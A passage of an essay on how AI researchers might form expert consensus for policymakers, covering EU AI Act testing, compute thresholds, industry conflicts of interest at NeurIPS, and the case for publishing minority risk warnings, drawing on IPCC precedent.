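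His first topics are sensibly narrow. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to run tests that reflect "the state of the art", and researchers could usefully agree on which tests qualify. He also suggests agreeing on how legislators should choose which models a law covers. Researchers can say how well computing power predicts danger, but choosing a threshold also depends on how many harmless companies a legislature is willing to burden.

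NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, and industry staff help to lead it. Bommasani thinks that conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That may be too optimistic, because a paper rarely affects a whole industry's profits. Debate may also fail to produce much agreement. In the extinction tournament, few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. The pilots would be cheap, though, and it would be useful to learn that researchers can't agree.

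### Minority warnings

A panel that seeks consensus can leave out the warnings a government most needs to hear. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and ten put it at 20%. If the panel reports only the majority view, it will give the risk as 0.1%, although the average of all 100 estimates is about 2%. The ten may be wrong, but a minister should know about their estimate.

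Similarly, the main projections in the IPCC's 2007 report put sea-level rise by the end of the century at 18 to 59 centimetres, but left out a possible acceleration in ice flow because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The report mentioned the omission, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. Bommasani acknowledges that a focus on consensus can play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

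The geographer Mike Hulme recommends official minority reports. In Doubleday and Wilsdon's collection, he notes that the IPCC's rules allowed them in its summaries for policymakers but that by 2013 it had never published one there. He argues that courts and parliaments keep their authority when members dissent, and that scientific panels could too. People may also trust a unanimous panel more if they can see that it allowed disagreement.

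An industry could find two friendly scientists and cite their minority report at every hearing, much as campaigners against climate rules used a few prominent physicists. A panel can make this harder by publishing how many members support each view, what evidence they rely on and who pays them. It should do this for minorities who see more risk than the majority as well as those who see less, because a minister can't know in advance which of them will turn out to be right.
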